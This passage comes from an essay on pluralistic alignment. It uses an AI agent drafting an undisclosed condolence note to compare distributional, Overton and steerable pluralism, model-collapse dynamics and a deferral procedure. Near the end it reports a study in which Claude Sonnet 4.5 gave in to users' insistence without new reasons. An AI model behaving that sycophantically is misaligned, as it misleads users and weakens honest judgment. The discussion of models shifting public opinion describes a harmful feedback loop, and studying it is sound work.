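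The difference matters when the facts change. Suppose the driver had borrowed the car from his brother. Someone who rejected the original excuse as irrelevant should reject this one too, but someone who objected to the theft no longer has an objection. Similarly, two systems might both label the condolence note deceptive, one on the grounds that the recipient has a false belief about who wrote it and the other on the grounds that machine-written sympathy is disrespectful. If the agent tells the recipient that an AI is writing, only the second is still a reason to object to the correspondence.

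But people also differ in their reasons. Machidon and colleagues let them select several moral principles for each case and measured the overlap between two selections, from 0 (no shared principles) to 1 (identical selections). On the excuses, the average overlap was 0.27 between two people and only slightly less, 0.24, between a person and a model. The leading models overlapped much more with one another, at 0.48, so using several of them would not reproduce the variety of human reasons.

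The study had only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background. A model's stated reason may also differ from whatever produced its verdict. The results are good evidence that matching verdicts can come with different explanations, but weaker evidence about how these models would judge a new case.

### Clear examples and marginal ones

To extend a term sensibly, a system also needs to distinguish clear examples from marginal ones. Most people consider murder a clearer example of harm than a slap. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) looked for this gradation inside 23 openly available models.

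The researchers used crowdsourced judgments to score how typical everyday actions were of ten moral categories, including care, harm, fairness and cheating. For each category, they averaged a model's internal activity on the most typical actions to find a central point. If the model's internal activity reflected the human scores, more typical actions would lie closer to that point. The correlation between closeness and typicality averaged 0.37 even in each model's best layer, and never exceeded 0.55.

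In 18 of the 23 models, the central points for care and harm also lay in similar rather than opposite directions. This may be partly because care and harm involve the same subjects, such as illness and suffering.

Li and colleagues then trained four models on about 251,000 human judgments. Standard preference training raised the accuracy of the models' verdicts to between 69% and 78% but left how the models arranged cases internally almost unchanged. Training aimed directly at that arrangement improved it considerably but raised accuracy only modestly.

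So better verdicts don't require a more human way of grouping cases. It is less clear how much the grouping matters for borderline cases. The typicality scores combine how strongly people judged an action with how much agreement they expected, so they don't quite measure how good an example the action is. A model might also store the gradation in a form these measurements don't detect. But if the gradation is missing, the model could be as confident about the correspondence as about a forged signature.

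### How verdicts can sharpen over generations

Developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones. If the agent's verdicts on correspondences enter the training data, its guess about an unjudged case can become the standard for later models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this interpretive lock-in. In one of their examples, social scientists use a model to label posts as "toxic" and then treat the labels as ground truth.

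The shares can change as well. Suppose a model gives one verdict 60% of the time and the opposite verdict 40% of the time. To get reliable labels, the developer runs the model twice on each case and keeps only verdicts on which both runs agree. Both runs give the majority verdict 36% of the time and the minority verdict 16% of the time, so the majority's share of the kept labels is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. In general, a share p becomes

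s(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If each new model reproduces the shares in its training labels and the developer filters its verdicts in the same way, the minority view soon disappears.

| Generation | Starting from 60/40 | Starting from 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60/40 | 60/30/10 |
| First | 69/31 | 78/20/2 |
| Second | 84/16 | 94/6/less than 0.1 |
| Third | 96/4 | 99.6/0.4/almost 0 |

Real training can exaggerate a majority in a single step. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions whose majority answers differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied one group's share of the training examples from 0% to 100% and trained three models with five combinations of methods. On questions that the training covered, every combination made the models favor the larger group by more than its share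 of the data.

The models also shifted toward the larger group on questions that the training did not cover, but the shift was smaller and leveled off once that group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. So an imbalance in opinions about old cases can affect answers about new ones. Letting the models reason before answering brought their answers much closer to the proportions in the data.

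Liu and colleagues also found that such a preference can be hard to remove. When the examples were balanced, further supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, restored the balance. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, left most of the original preference in place.

The preference can also spread through training data that contains no opinion questions. The researchers had models with different leanings answer 5,000 ordinary questions, on topics such as mathematics, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up some of the original models' leanings. A developer who trains a new model on an old model's answers may therefore pass on the old model's view of deception, even after removing every verdict about it.

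### Does sharpening always happen?

Newer models seem more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that larger and more recent models, including GPT-5.1, usually put most of their probability on one option in a moral scenario, while Llama 2 7B was often less certain. But the models differ in size, data and training methods, so the comparison can't show that the newer ones inherited sharper verdicts from their predecessors.

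*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that sharpening is not inevitable. The researchers gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or misanthropy and repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. The traits usually persisted or faded. When the outputs were free-form documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials.

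The traits did grow reliably when the researchers kept updating the same model with DPO, training it to prefer its own recent outputs to those of the initial model. Restarting from the initial model in each round mostly prevented this. The traits concerned tone and belief, and the study didn't measure how often models gave each side of a dispute. Still, it suggests that repeated squaring is a pessimistic assumption and that developers can reduce the risk by restarting from an earlier model.

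*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that some models err in the opposite direction, producing more varied outputs than the people they should match. It also describes evidence that human raters favor conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more such ratings would not remove the bias.

### Drift and missing views

A system that samples faithfully avoids sharpening but remains exposed to chance. If a model gives a verdict 60% of the time and produces 100 labels, the standard deviation of that verdict's share is

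√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

The share in the labels will therefore typically differ from 60% by about five percentage points. If the next model learns only from those labels and produces 100 of its own, it adds another error to the first. The average share over many such chains stays at 60%, but after ten generations the standard deviation of the share is about 15 points.

Rare views are at greater risk of disappearing. A view that a model gives 10% of the time has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of being missing from a set of 20 labels. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of someone who rolls a die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match the results. The new die can never land on 2. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes a related concern, that marginalized communities may lose representation earlier than others because their material is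 rarer.

Even with faithful sampling, if the copying continues long enough without new labels, one view will eventually have all the labels, and chance will determine which view everybody gets. For the condolence note, view A has a 60% chance of being that view, view B 30% and view C 10%.

Drift is much smaller with more labels. With 10,000 labels, the standard deviation after one generation is only half a point. Drift is therefore mainly a problem for narrow kinds of cases with few labels, which are likely to include new ones.

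Stable shares can also hide a change in which cases receive a verdict. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained small image models on a mixture of real clothing pictures and earlier models' outputs, some of which they had deliberately distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still identified more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Similarly, a model might keep calling 30% of messages deceptive but apply that label to odd borderline messages instead of obvious lies.

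Chance and the models' own starting assumptions can both shape a chain of models. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) draws on a theorem about a chain of learners, each of whom updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then teaches the next. Under the theorem's conditions, the chain ends up reflecting the learners' starting assumptions, whatever the original data contained. A long chain of judging models might therefore end up reflecting the models' built-in leanings, even if the original labels came from a careful survey.

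Guo and colleagues trained language models on their own writing for ten generations. The systematic link between sentence form and meaning survived when they kept the passages that did best on tests such as answering questions about the passage, but not when they kept a random 70%. Those tests served as an outside check, which for contested judgments would have to come from people's verdicts.

None of this makes collapse inevitable. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) identifies eight conflicting definitions of "model collapse" and argues that people who predict catastrophe misread the evidence. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends on whether a model learns from unstable sources, and that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if that source is stable.

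Fresh human judgments help, but they may not remove the distortion. Suppose half of each generation's labels come from a new survey that still shows 60/40, and the other half come from the previous model after the two-run filter. The majority's share then moves from 60% to 65%, 68% and 71%, and settles at 75%, where

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × s(0.75) = 0.75

The minority keeps a quarter of the labels, which is much better than keeping none but well short of its 40%. The developer would also have to change the filter to match the survey.

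### What if the system has changed people's minds?

New surveys are a weaker check if the system has influenced the respondents. Suppose agents send millions of undisclosed condolence notes over five years, and a new survey then finds 80/15/5. People may have received such notes and found they didn't mind. Or they may have asked a model whether the notes were deceptive and accepted its answer.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this feedback mathematically, with one AI system and N − 1 users who are trying to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI learns from the users' beliefs and reports a combined estimate. Users treat that estimate as independent evidence, but it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

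If the AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁ and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, the group fails to converge on the truth when

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1. A large population won't necessarily have this problem, because the weight given to each person may fall as the population grows.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a language model. On one topic, the simulated people began in two camps and held nearly the same opinion after 200 rounds. In real ChatGPT conversations, they found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after OpenAI released new GPT versions, but in some cases diversity rose over time. A new version can also change who uses ChatGPT and what they use it for, so these data don't show that the models changed people's opinions.

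The mathematical model assumes a correct answer, which a contested judgment may not have, but the double counting is a problem either way. If people adopt view A because the agent keeps endorsing it, a survey of those people adds little independent support for view A. A company that sells the agent could shift public opinion through its default settings and then cite the new opinion to justify those settings.

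Keeping the old survey forever would also be a mistake, because the original 100 people were judging an unfamiliar practice, and later respondents may know much more about how it affects the bereaved. Gallie also expected changing circumstances to modify contested concepts in ways nobody could predict.

Comparing people with different amounts of exposure would help. Suppose agents always disclose their authorship in one country and never do in another, otherwise similar country. If support for view A starts at 60% in both and rises to 65% in the first and 80% in the second, the extra 15 points may be due to the notes whose authorship wasn't disclosed. Researchers could then ask people why they changed their minds. Someone who answers "I found out later and didn't mind" has experience that the earlier respondents lacked, while someone who answers "everyone does it now" may only have become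 used to the practice.

A developer has good reason to replace old judgments with new ones when judgments have also shifted among people with little exposure to the system, or when the shift is based on something people have learned. Otherwise, the developer should keep both surveys, with their dates, and continue to treat the case as contested.

### Extending a term or changing it

An agent that decides whether the correspondence is deceptive extends the term "deceptive", because earlier uses left that case open. It would change the term if it stopped calling a forged signature on a bank form deceptive, or started treating a surprise party as a serious breach of "do not deceive".

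Developers can look for such changes by testing every new model on a fixed set of cases on which people clearly agree. The set should include many typical cases, since the overall share of "deceptive" verdicts could stay the same while the clearest examples disappear, as the typical bags did.

But a term's meaning can also change through small steps that never reverse a settled verdict. One model might approve the condolence note, its successor a reply, the next model a month of letters, and a later one a phone call imitating the client's voice. Each case resembles the one before, and nobody had judged the later ones. Developers therefore need to compare new cases with the ones people originally judged, as well as with the previous model's verdicts.

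People's reasons for their verdicts provide another check, as in the account of precedent that Heydari and Leowald describe. If people accepted secretaries' letters because the employer read and signed each one, that reason doesn't support letters that the client never sees. Someone could still defend such letters on other grounds, but should have to state those grounds. This check works only if the developer records people's reasons along with their verdicts.

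Changing a term isn't always wrong. Many people now use "cruel" for treatment of animals that earlier generations accepted, and few would want to reverse that. But people argued for that change in public, where opponents could answer them. When a model changes a term through its training data, nobody gets that opportunity.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that courts can decline to rule on a dispute until the wider debate has matured. An agent sometimes has to act before then, but its developer can mark the agent's verdict as provisional and keep it out of the next model's training data until people have judged the case.

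## Can the three targets be combined in one procedure?

An agent still has to reach a verdict on the correspondence, even if it marks that verdict as provisional. Distributional pluralism gives it the share of people who hold each view, Overton pluralism gives it a list of the views that deserve weight, and steerable pluralism gives it an answer from a specified perspective. A combined procedure has to convert one of these into another, and each conversion needs information that the starting point doesn't contain.

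### What converts into what

| Starting point | What the conversion needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of 60/30/10 | A minimum level of support | A window: A, B and C at 5%, or A and B at 15% |
| A window of A, B and C | A survey | Shares |
| Answers from several perspectives | A weight for each perspective | Shares |
| Answers from several perspectives | A judgment about which are reasonable | A window |
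| Shares | A record of who gave which answer | Perspectives of particular groups |

Sorensen and colleagues suggest building the Overton window from the share of people who hold each view, by including every view that meets a minimum level of support. The shares can't be recovered from the window. If views A, B and C all clear a 5% threshold, view A's share could be anything from 5% to 90%. If a view was instead included because of the evidence for it, it may have no supporters at all.

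The effect of a support threshold also depends on how finely researchers divide the views. View B, that the condolence note is deceptive, has 30% support. If researchers group its supporters by their reasons, they might find three versions of view B with 10% support each. A 15% threshold would then remove all three, although nobody has changed their mind.

To get from perspectives to shares, a system can use the same weighted sum that combines groups into a population, with perspectives in place of groups. The result is a mixture formula:

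P(y | x) = Σ wₐ P(y | x, a)

Here wₐ is the weight of perspective a, and the weights add up to 1. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if the perspectives belong to groups of people, the formula holds only when the groups don't overlap and together include everyone. Suppose 70 of the 100 people have sent a note through an assistant, 50 have received one, and 20 have done both. Weighting the two groups by size would count those 20 people twice.

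A developer without a survey may give every perspective the same weight, so views A, B and C get 1/3 each. But suppose someone splits view A into two variants, one based on the custom of secretaries drafting letters and one based on the claim that the sympathy is real no matter who typed it. Each of the four perspectives now gets 1/4, and view A's total weight rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With five variants it would be 5/7, or 71%. A model that brainstorms perspectives could do this by accident, since it may find more ways to phrase a familiar view than an unfamiliar one.

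The remedy is to average the variants of a view before combining it with other views. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with demographic groups built from public statistics. Its system writes several perspectives for each group and predicts how someone with each perspective would answer a survey question. It averages the predictions within each group first, so extra perspectives don't give a group more weight. On 28,763 combinations of question and country, its predictions were 12.8% to 24.5% closer to real survey answers than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier system described below.

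Writing only one perspective per group made the predictions much worse. In a test with one model, the average Jensen-Shannon distance rose from 0.21 to 0.31 for whole countries and from 0.27 to 0.38 for groups within them. The group-level result shows that the better national predictions from writing more than one perspective didn't come only from errors cancelling out across groups.

Wu and colleagues also compared ways of weighting the groups. Equal weights did slightly better than population weights (0.267 against 0.275 with one model, where lower is better), apparently because predictions for the largest groups tended to be the least accurate. They caution that equal weighting is not a universal rule of fairness. Its results also depend on how the groups are defined.

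### One pool of perspectives for all three targets

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built an early system that serves all three targets from the same material. They trained six small "community" models on news and social media from the political left, center and right. Each one comments on a question, and a larger model uses the comments in a different way for each target:

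- For Overton pluralism, it summarizes all the comments in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it produces answer probabilities after reading each comment separately, and the system combines them with the mixture formula.

With the two main models tested, the system covered 28% and 50% more of the relevant values than the best alternative. When asked to judge situations by a particular value, ChatGPT was right 73.0% of the time with the comments and 65.9% with a prompt alone. Feng and colleagues could also add a missing perspective without retraining the large model. A community model trained on texts about Asian cultures brought answers for Japan and India 5.2% closer to survey results, and one for African cultures brought answers for Nigeria and Kenya 6.7% closer.

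But the larger model often left out the smaller models' comments. An automatic check found that only 51% of the comments were reflected in the final answers, and about a third of the sentences in those answers weren't based on any comment. A summary of opinion on the condolence note could therefore omit view C and add a claim that nobody made.

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) found that, on health questions, simply asking a model to reflect diverse values covered more of them than the more complex Modular Pluralism method did. This held for all eight instruction-tuned models they tested. With ChatGPT, coverage was 32% with the simple request and 18% with Modular Pluralism.

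Two later systems replaced the community models. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents EthosAgents, which generates six personas for each question, such as a public health official concerned with collective wellbeing. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) selects the six most relevant values from a list of 31 and writes a comment for each by shifting the model's internal activity toward that value. The values stay in separate comments because mixing several made the model unstable and weakened each value. The table compares the systems on the original Modular Pluralism tests, with Llama 2 13B as the main model.

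| System | Values covered | Steering accuracy | Distance from target shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism | 22.2% | 34.5% | 0.56 |
| EthosAgents | 30.0% | 37.7% | 0.38 |
| VISPA | 30.3% | 37.3% | 0.25 |

The later systems are clearly better at matching shares, but they still cover less than a third of the values. Llama 2 is also very old by late 2026. Fu and colleagues say that coordinating several models for every answer is slow and complicated, which is partly why they trained a single model.

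None of these systems chooses which target suits a case. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests choosing one target for each use, such as Overton pluralism for an application that advises voters and steerable pluralism for characters in a game. That works for a product with one job, but an agent that handles a client's letters may have to notice a disagreement, explain it to the client and act on it within the same task.

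### A panel of modeled people

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) combined steering with population shares in a single verdict. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. They trained a model to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment.

Whoever deploys the system chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The software fills the 12 seats with randomly chosen people who fit that makeup, averages their predicted ratings, and repeats this 100 times. The verdict is the median of those averages. The seats act as weights in a mixture, but they are assigned to people rather than views, so splitting a view into variants can't increase its influence.

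The model's predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one rating per comment. A version given only people's demographic groups was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from what the model had learned about individuals. For the average rating of ten people, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. An error of 0.27 can still change some verdicts, because a comment counts as toxic at 1 or above, and one with a predicted average of 0.9 could easily have a real average of 1.1.

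Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to choose juries. The 16 juries they analyzed had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original group of raters, and using these juries changed 13.6% of verdicts on average. Pairs of raters had disagreed more often about the comments whose verdicts changed (46%, compared with 37% for the rest), so the choice of jurors matters most when a comment is contested.

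The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose senders of condolence notes rate the agent's note 0.6 for deceptiveness on average and recipients rate it 1.3, with the same cutoff of 1. A jury of six senders and six recipients averages 0.95, so the note passes. Replacing one sender with a recipient raises the average to 1.01, and the note fails. If changing one seat reverses the verdict, the agent probably shouldn't rely on the panel alone.

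Gordon and colleagues warn that a company could use such juries to avoid responsibility for its decisions. Someone has to choose the jury, decide which cases it hears and determine what follows from its verdict. The modeled jurors also never talk to one another, so none of them can suggest a disclosure that would satisfy the rest.

### A combined procedure

The following procedure is a new construction from these parts, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

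1. Estimate how people would divide on the case, and how uncertain that estimate is.
2. Form the window from the views with enough support or good evidence, and keep any view whose support may be above the threshold.
3. If some available option, including waiting, is acceptable on every view in the window, take it.
4. If there is no such option, ask a person with the authority to decide, provided that an answer can arrive before the delay does serious harm.
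5. If nobody can answer in time, apply the perspective that the developer fixed in advance, as narrowly and reversibly as possible.
6. Record the readings that lost and the reason for rejecting them.
7. Don't count the agent's verdict as new evidence of what people think.

The procedure uses distributional pluralism only to estimate disagreement, so the agent never draws a verdict at random. The agent first uses the Overton window to look for an act that every view accepts, because such an act doesn't require anyone to rule on who is right. If there isn't one, the agent turns to a person, who can add facts and options and take responsibility for the result. It uses steerable pluralism last, because judging from a fixed perspective overrules somebody.

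The provisions about asking people and keeping records draw most on *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026), which uses social theory to design agents that coordinate several perspectives. The paper defines a perspective by a role instead of a personality. A role comes with obligations, acceptable kinds of evidence, limits of authority, and conditions for deferring, challenging or escalating. The paper also calls for an explicit rule for ending a discussion, such as a vote, arbitration or referral to a person. A system that excludes a claim should record which constraint excluded it and whether a policy, an expert or a person settled the matter.

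Their example is a scheduling assistant for a clinic. A patient's chronic pain is getting worse, the first specialist appointment is in six weeks, and she can't afford more time off work. The clinical role favors reassessment, the patient-advocacy role emphasizes the cost of extra visits, and the institutional role favors keeping urgent appointments for patients who meet the criteria. Under the system's rule, clinical risk may take priority when there are signs of possible harm, and the patient's burden then helps determine which of the acceptable options to choose. The assistant advises her to contact the clinic through its existing triage process and suggests ways to limit the disruption.

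Ratto and colleagues report no experiment, so the example shows only how such a system might work. It also contains two kinds of resolution. The triage process is a compromise that all three roles could accept. The priority for clinical risk is a perspective that someone fixed beforehand, and it would decide the matter if no compromise existed.

### The procedure applied to the condolence note

For the original note, the agent starts from the survey of 100 people. View B, held by 30% of them, could plausibly be held by 22% to 40% of the wider population, and view C, held by 10%, by 6% to 17%. If the threshold is 15%, view B is clearly in the window. View C might be, so the agent keeps it.

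The note with a disclosure is acceptable under all three views, so the agent sends it without waking the client. It records that it rejected the plain note because of view B. View C's uncertain place in the window doesn't affect the decision, because the note with a disclosure is acceptable whether or not view C is included.

Now suppose the client has forbidden any mention of AI, which rules out the disclosed note, and the funeral is this morning. The charter also includes the rule "do not distress the bereaved", and the window for that rule includes the view that silence from a close friend on the day of the funeral would break it. No remaining option suits everyone, because the plain note fails on view B and holding it back fails on this other view.

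The agent therefore calls the client. It should ask about things the client is entitled to decide, such as whether to lift the ban on mentioning AI. The client might also dictate two sentences, which would add the option of sending a short note that the client actually composed. That would largely remove View B's objection.

If the client doesn't answer, the agent applies the developer's fixed perspective. Suppose that, under this perspective, undisclosed AI authorship of personal letters is deceptive, and avoiding it matters more than giving comfort. The agent then holds the note back, keeps the draft ready and tells the client why. The client can still send the note late, but couldn't take it back once the recipient had read it. The decision applies only to this note and doesn't commit the agent to holding back birthday cards.

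With this outcome, the widow hears nothing from a friend on the day of the funeral, and the people who consider that the greater wrong have lost. A developer who ranked comfort first would have sent the plain note, and the people who hold view B would have lost instead. The procedure only makes clear which choice decided the case and who made it.

### What does deferral cost?

Asking people takes time and attention. If an agent sends 1,000 notes a day and asks about 5% of them, its clients or reviewers get 50 questions a day and may start approving whatever it proposes. The agent should need to ask fewer questions if it first looks for an option that suits everyone, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

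Asking a person doesn't remove the disagreement either. Suppose the agent sends hard cases to whichever reviewer is on duty, and the reviewers hold views A, B and C in the same proportions as the public. The outcome then has the same odds as drawing a view at random in those proportions. Unlike a random draw, a reviewer can ask questions, suggest a new option and explain her decision. But two clients with identical notes could still get opposite answers, unless the reviewers work from shared guidance or publish decisions that bind later ones.

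The agent may also mistake pressure for an answer. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* describes a test in which users stated a contested view and then insisted on it without offering new reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and raters judged that only 18% of its revisions rested on new evidence, arguments or considerations. The test was small and the researchers wrote the prompts, but it suggests that a client who snaps "just send it" might get the plain note without having decided anything about the ban. The client can state their own wishes and the facts of their situation, but has too much at stake to settle what "deceptive" means for the recipient.

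### Who gains from a wide window?

Any view in the window can block an option, so people have a reason to fight over which views it includes. Someone who dislikes AI letters might push to include the view that machines should never write condolences.

When no option passes, the case goes to a person or to the fixed perspective. A developer that controls the fixed perspective can therefore send more cases to it by adding views to the window, while appearing generous to minorities. A developer that wants its agents to send plain notes may instead try to keep view B out.

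Repeating a view gives its supporters no advantage, because five variants of view A block the same acts as one. A view adds a veto only if it forbids something the other views allow. A useful check is to record how often each view was the only one to block an option. If a single view blocks most of the options that all the others accept, people outside the company should review the evidence for including it. The developer should also fix the window for a whole class of messages before any case arises, when it is harder to predict who will benefit.

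The opposite trick is to split view B into three parts that each fall below the threshold. The developer can guard against this differently, by applying the threshold to everyone who objects to an act, whatever their reasons. Thirty people object to the plain note under view B, however researchers sort their arguments.

### How accurate does the estimate have to be?

An error in the estimated shares matters only if it changes which options pass. For the original condolence note, view B's support could fall from 30% to 5% and the disclosed note would still be acceptable. In the variant, a fall below 15% would remove view B from the window, and the agent would send the plain note.

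A survey of 100 people can usually distinguish 30% from 15%, but a simulation may be unable to. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' tests, the average distance between predictions and real survey answers was between 0.24 and 0.33 with equal weights, depending on the model and the questions. A prediction of 70/30/0 when the real split is 60/30/10 would miss view C entirely and still have a smaller distance, 0.23.

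A sensible rule would let simulated opinion add a view to the window but never remove one. Including a view that hardly anyone holds may lead to an unnecessary question or delay, but omitting one that many people hold may lead the agent to do something they consider seriously wrong, without anyone noticing there was an objection. The rule widens the window, though, so the developer should replace simulated estimates with survey results when it can.

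### Whose standards apply?

The hardest objection to answer is that the procedure itself depends on contested choices. Reasonable people can disagree about the support threshold, the charter that contains the fixed perspective, and the population whose views count. If a developer makes these choices alone, the dispute remains unresolved and fewer people will see it.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* faces the same problem in its own test. Someone has to decide whether a model changed its position for a good reason or simply gave in, and people disagree about what counts as a good reason. The paper proposes applying the three kinds of pluralism to the scoring standard itself:

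- **Overton-meta:** a panel covers the range of reasonable standards, and the result is a range of scores.
- **Steerable-meta:** each score comes with a stated standard. A strict one might accept only peer-reviewed evidence, while a permissive one might also accept personal experience or moral intuition.
- **Distributional-meta:** the scores reflect the standards that people hold where the model will be used.

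The paper doesn't apply these modes to an agent's decisions, but they can be extended to the procedure's three contested choices. The Overton mode suits the threshold, because the developer can run the procedure with every reasonably defensible threshold and see whether the result changes. The disclosed note passes at 5%, at 15% and even at 35%, when only view A is left in the window, so nobody has to choose a threshold for that case. In the variant, the plain note fails at 5% and 15% but passes at 35%, so the developer has to choose a threshold and justify it.

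The steerable mode suits the charter because the agent can name the charter it followed and note what a rival charter would have required. A record such as "I held this back under the rule on authorship, but would have sent it under a charter that ranked comfort first" shows the client what to challenge.

The distributional mode suits the population, but the result depends heavily on who is included. In the earlier example, senders of notes split 80/10/10 and recipients split 40/50/10. With a 15% threshold, view B is outside the senders' window but inside the recipients'. A developer that surveys only its own customers would conclude that too few people object to the plain note for their view to be considered.

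Ratto and colleagues use the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory of fields to explain why such results aren't neutral. Some people in any field have more authority than others to define what counts as valid knowledge or acceptable practice, and opinion surveys partly reflect this unequal authority. Ratto and colleagues therefore treat the choice of population and weights as a policy decision, and want systems to show which groups contributed to a result. For the note, the survey should at least include people who might receive one.

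These steps don't end the regress completely. People can also disagree about which thresholds are reasonable enough to try and who should sit on the panel that decides. Checking whether the result holds under different choices reduces the number of cases where these disagreements matter. In the remaining cases, someone has to make a decision that others can see and reopen, as courts and legislatures do. A committee that includes people who have received such notes could set the threshold for two years, publish its reasons and hear complaints in the meantime.
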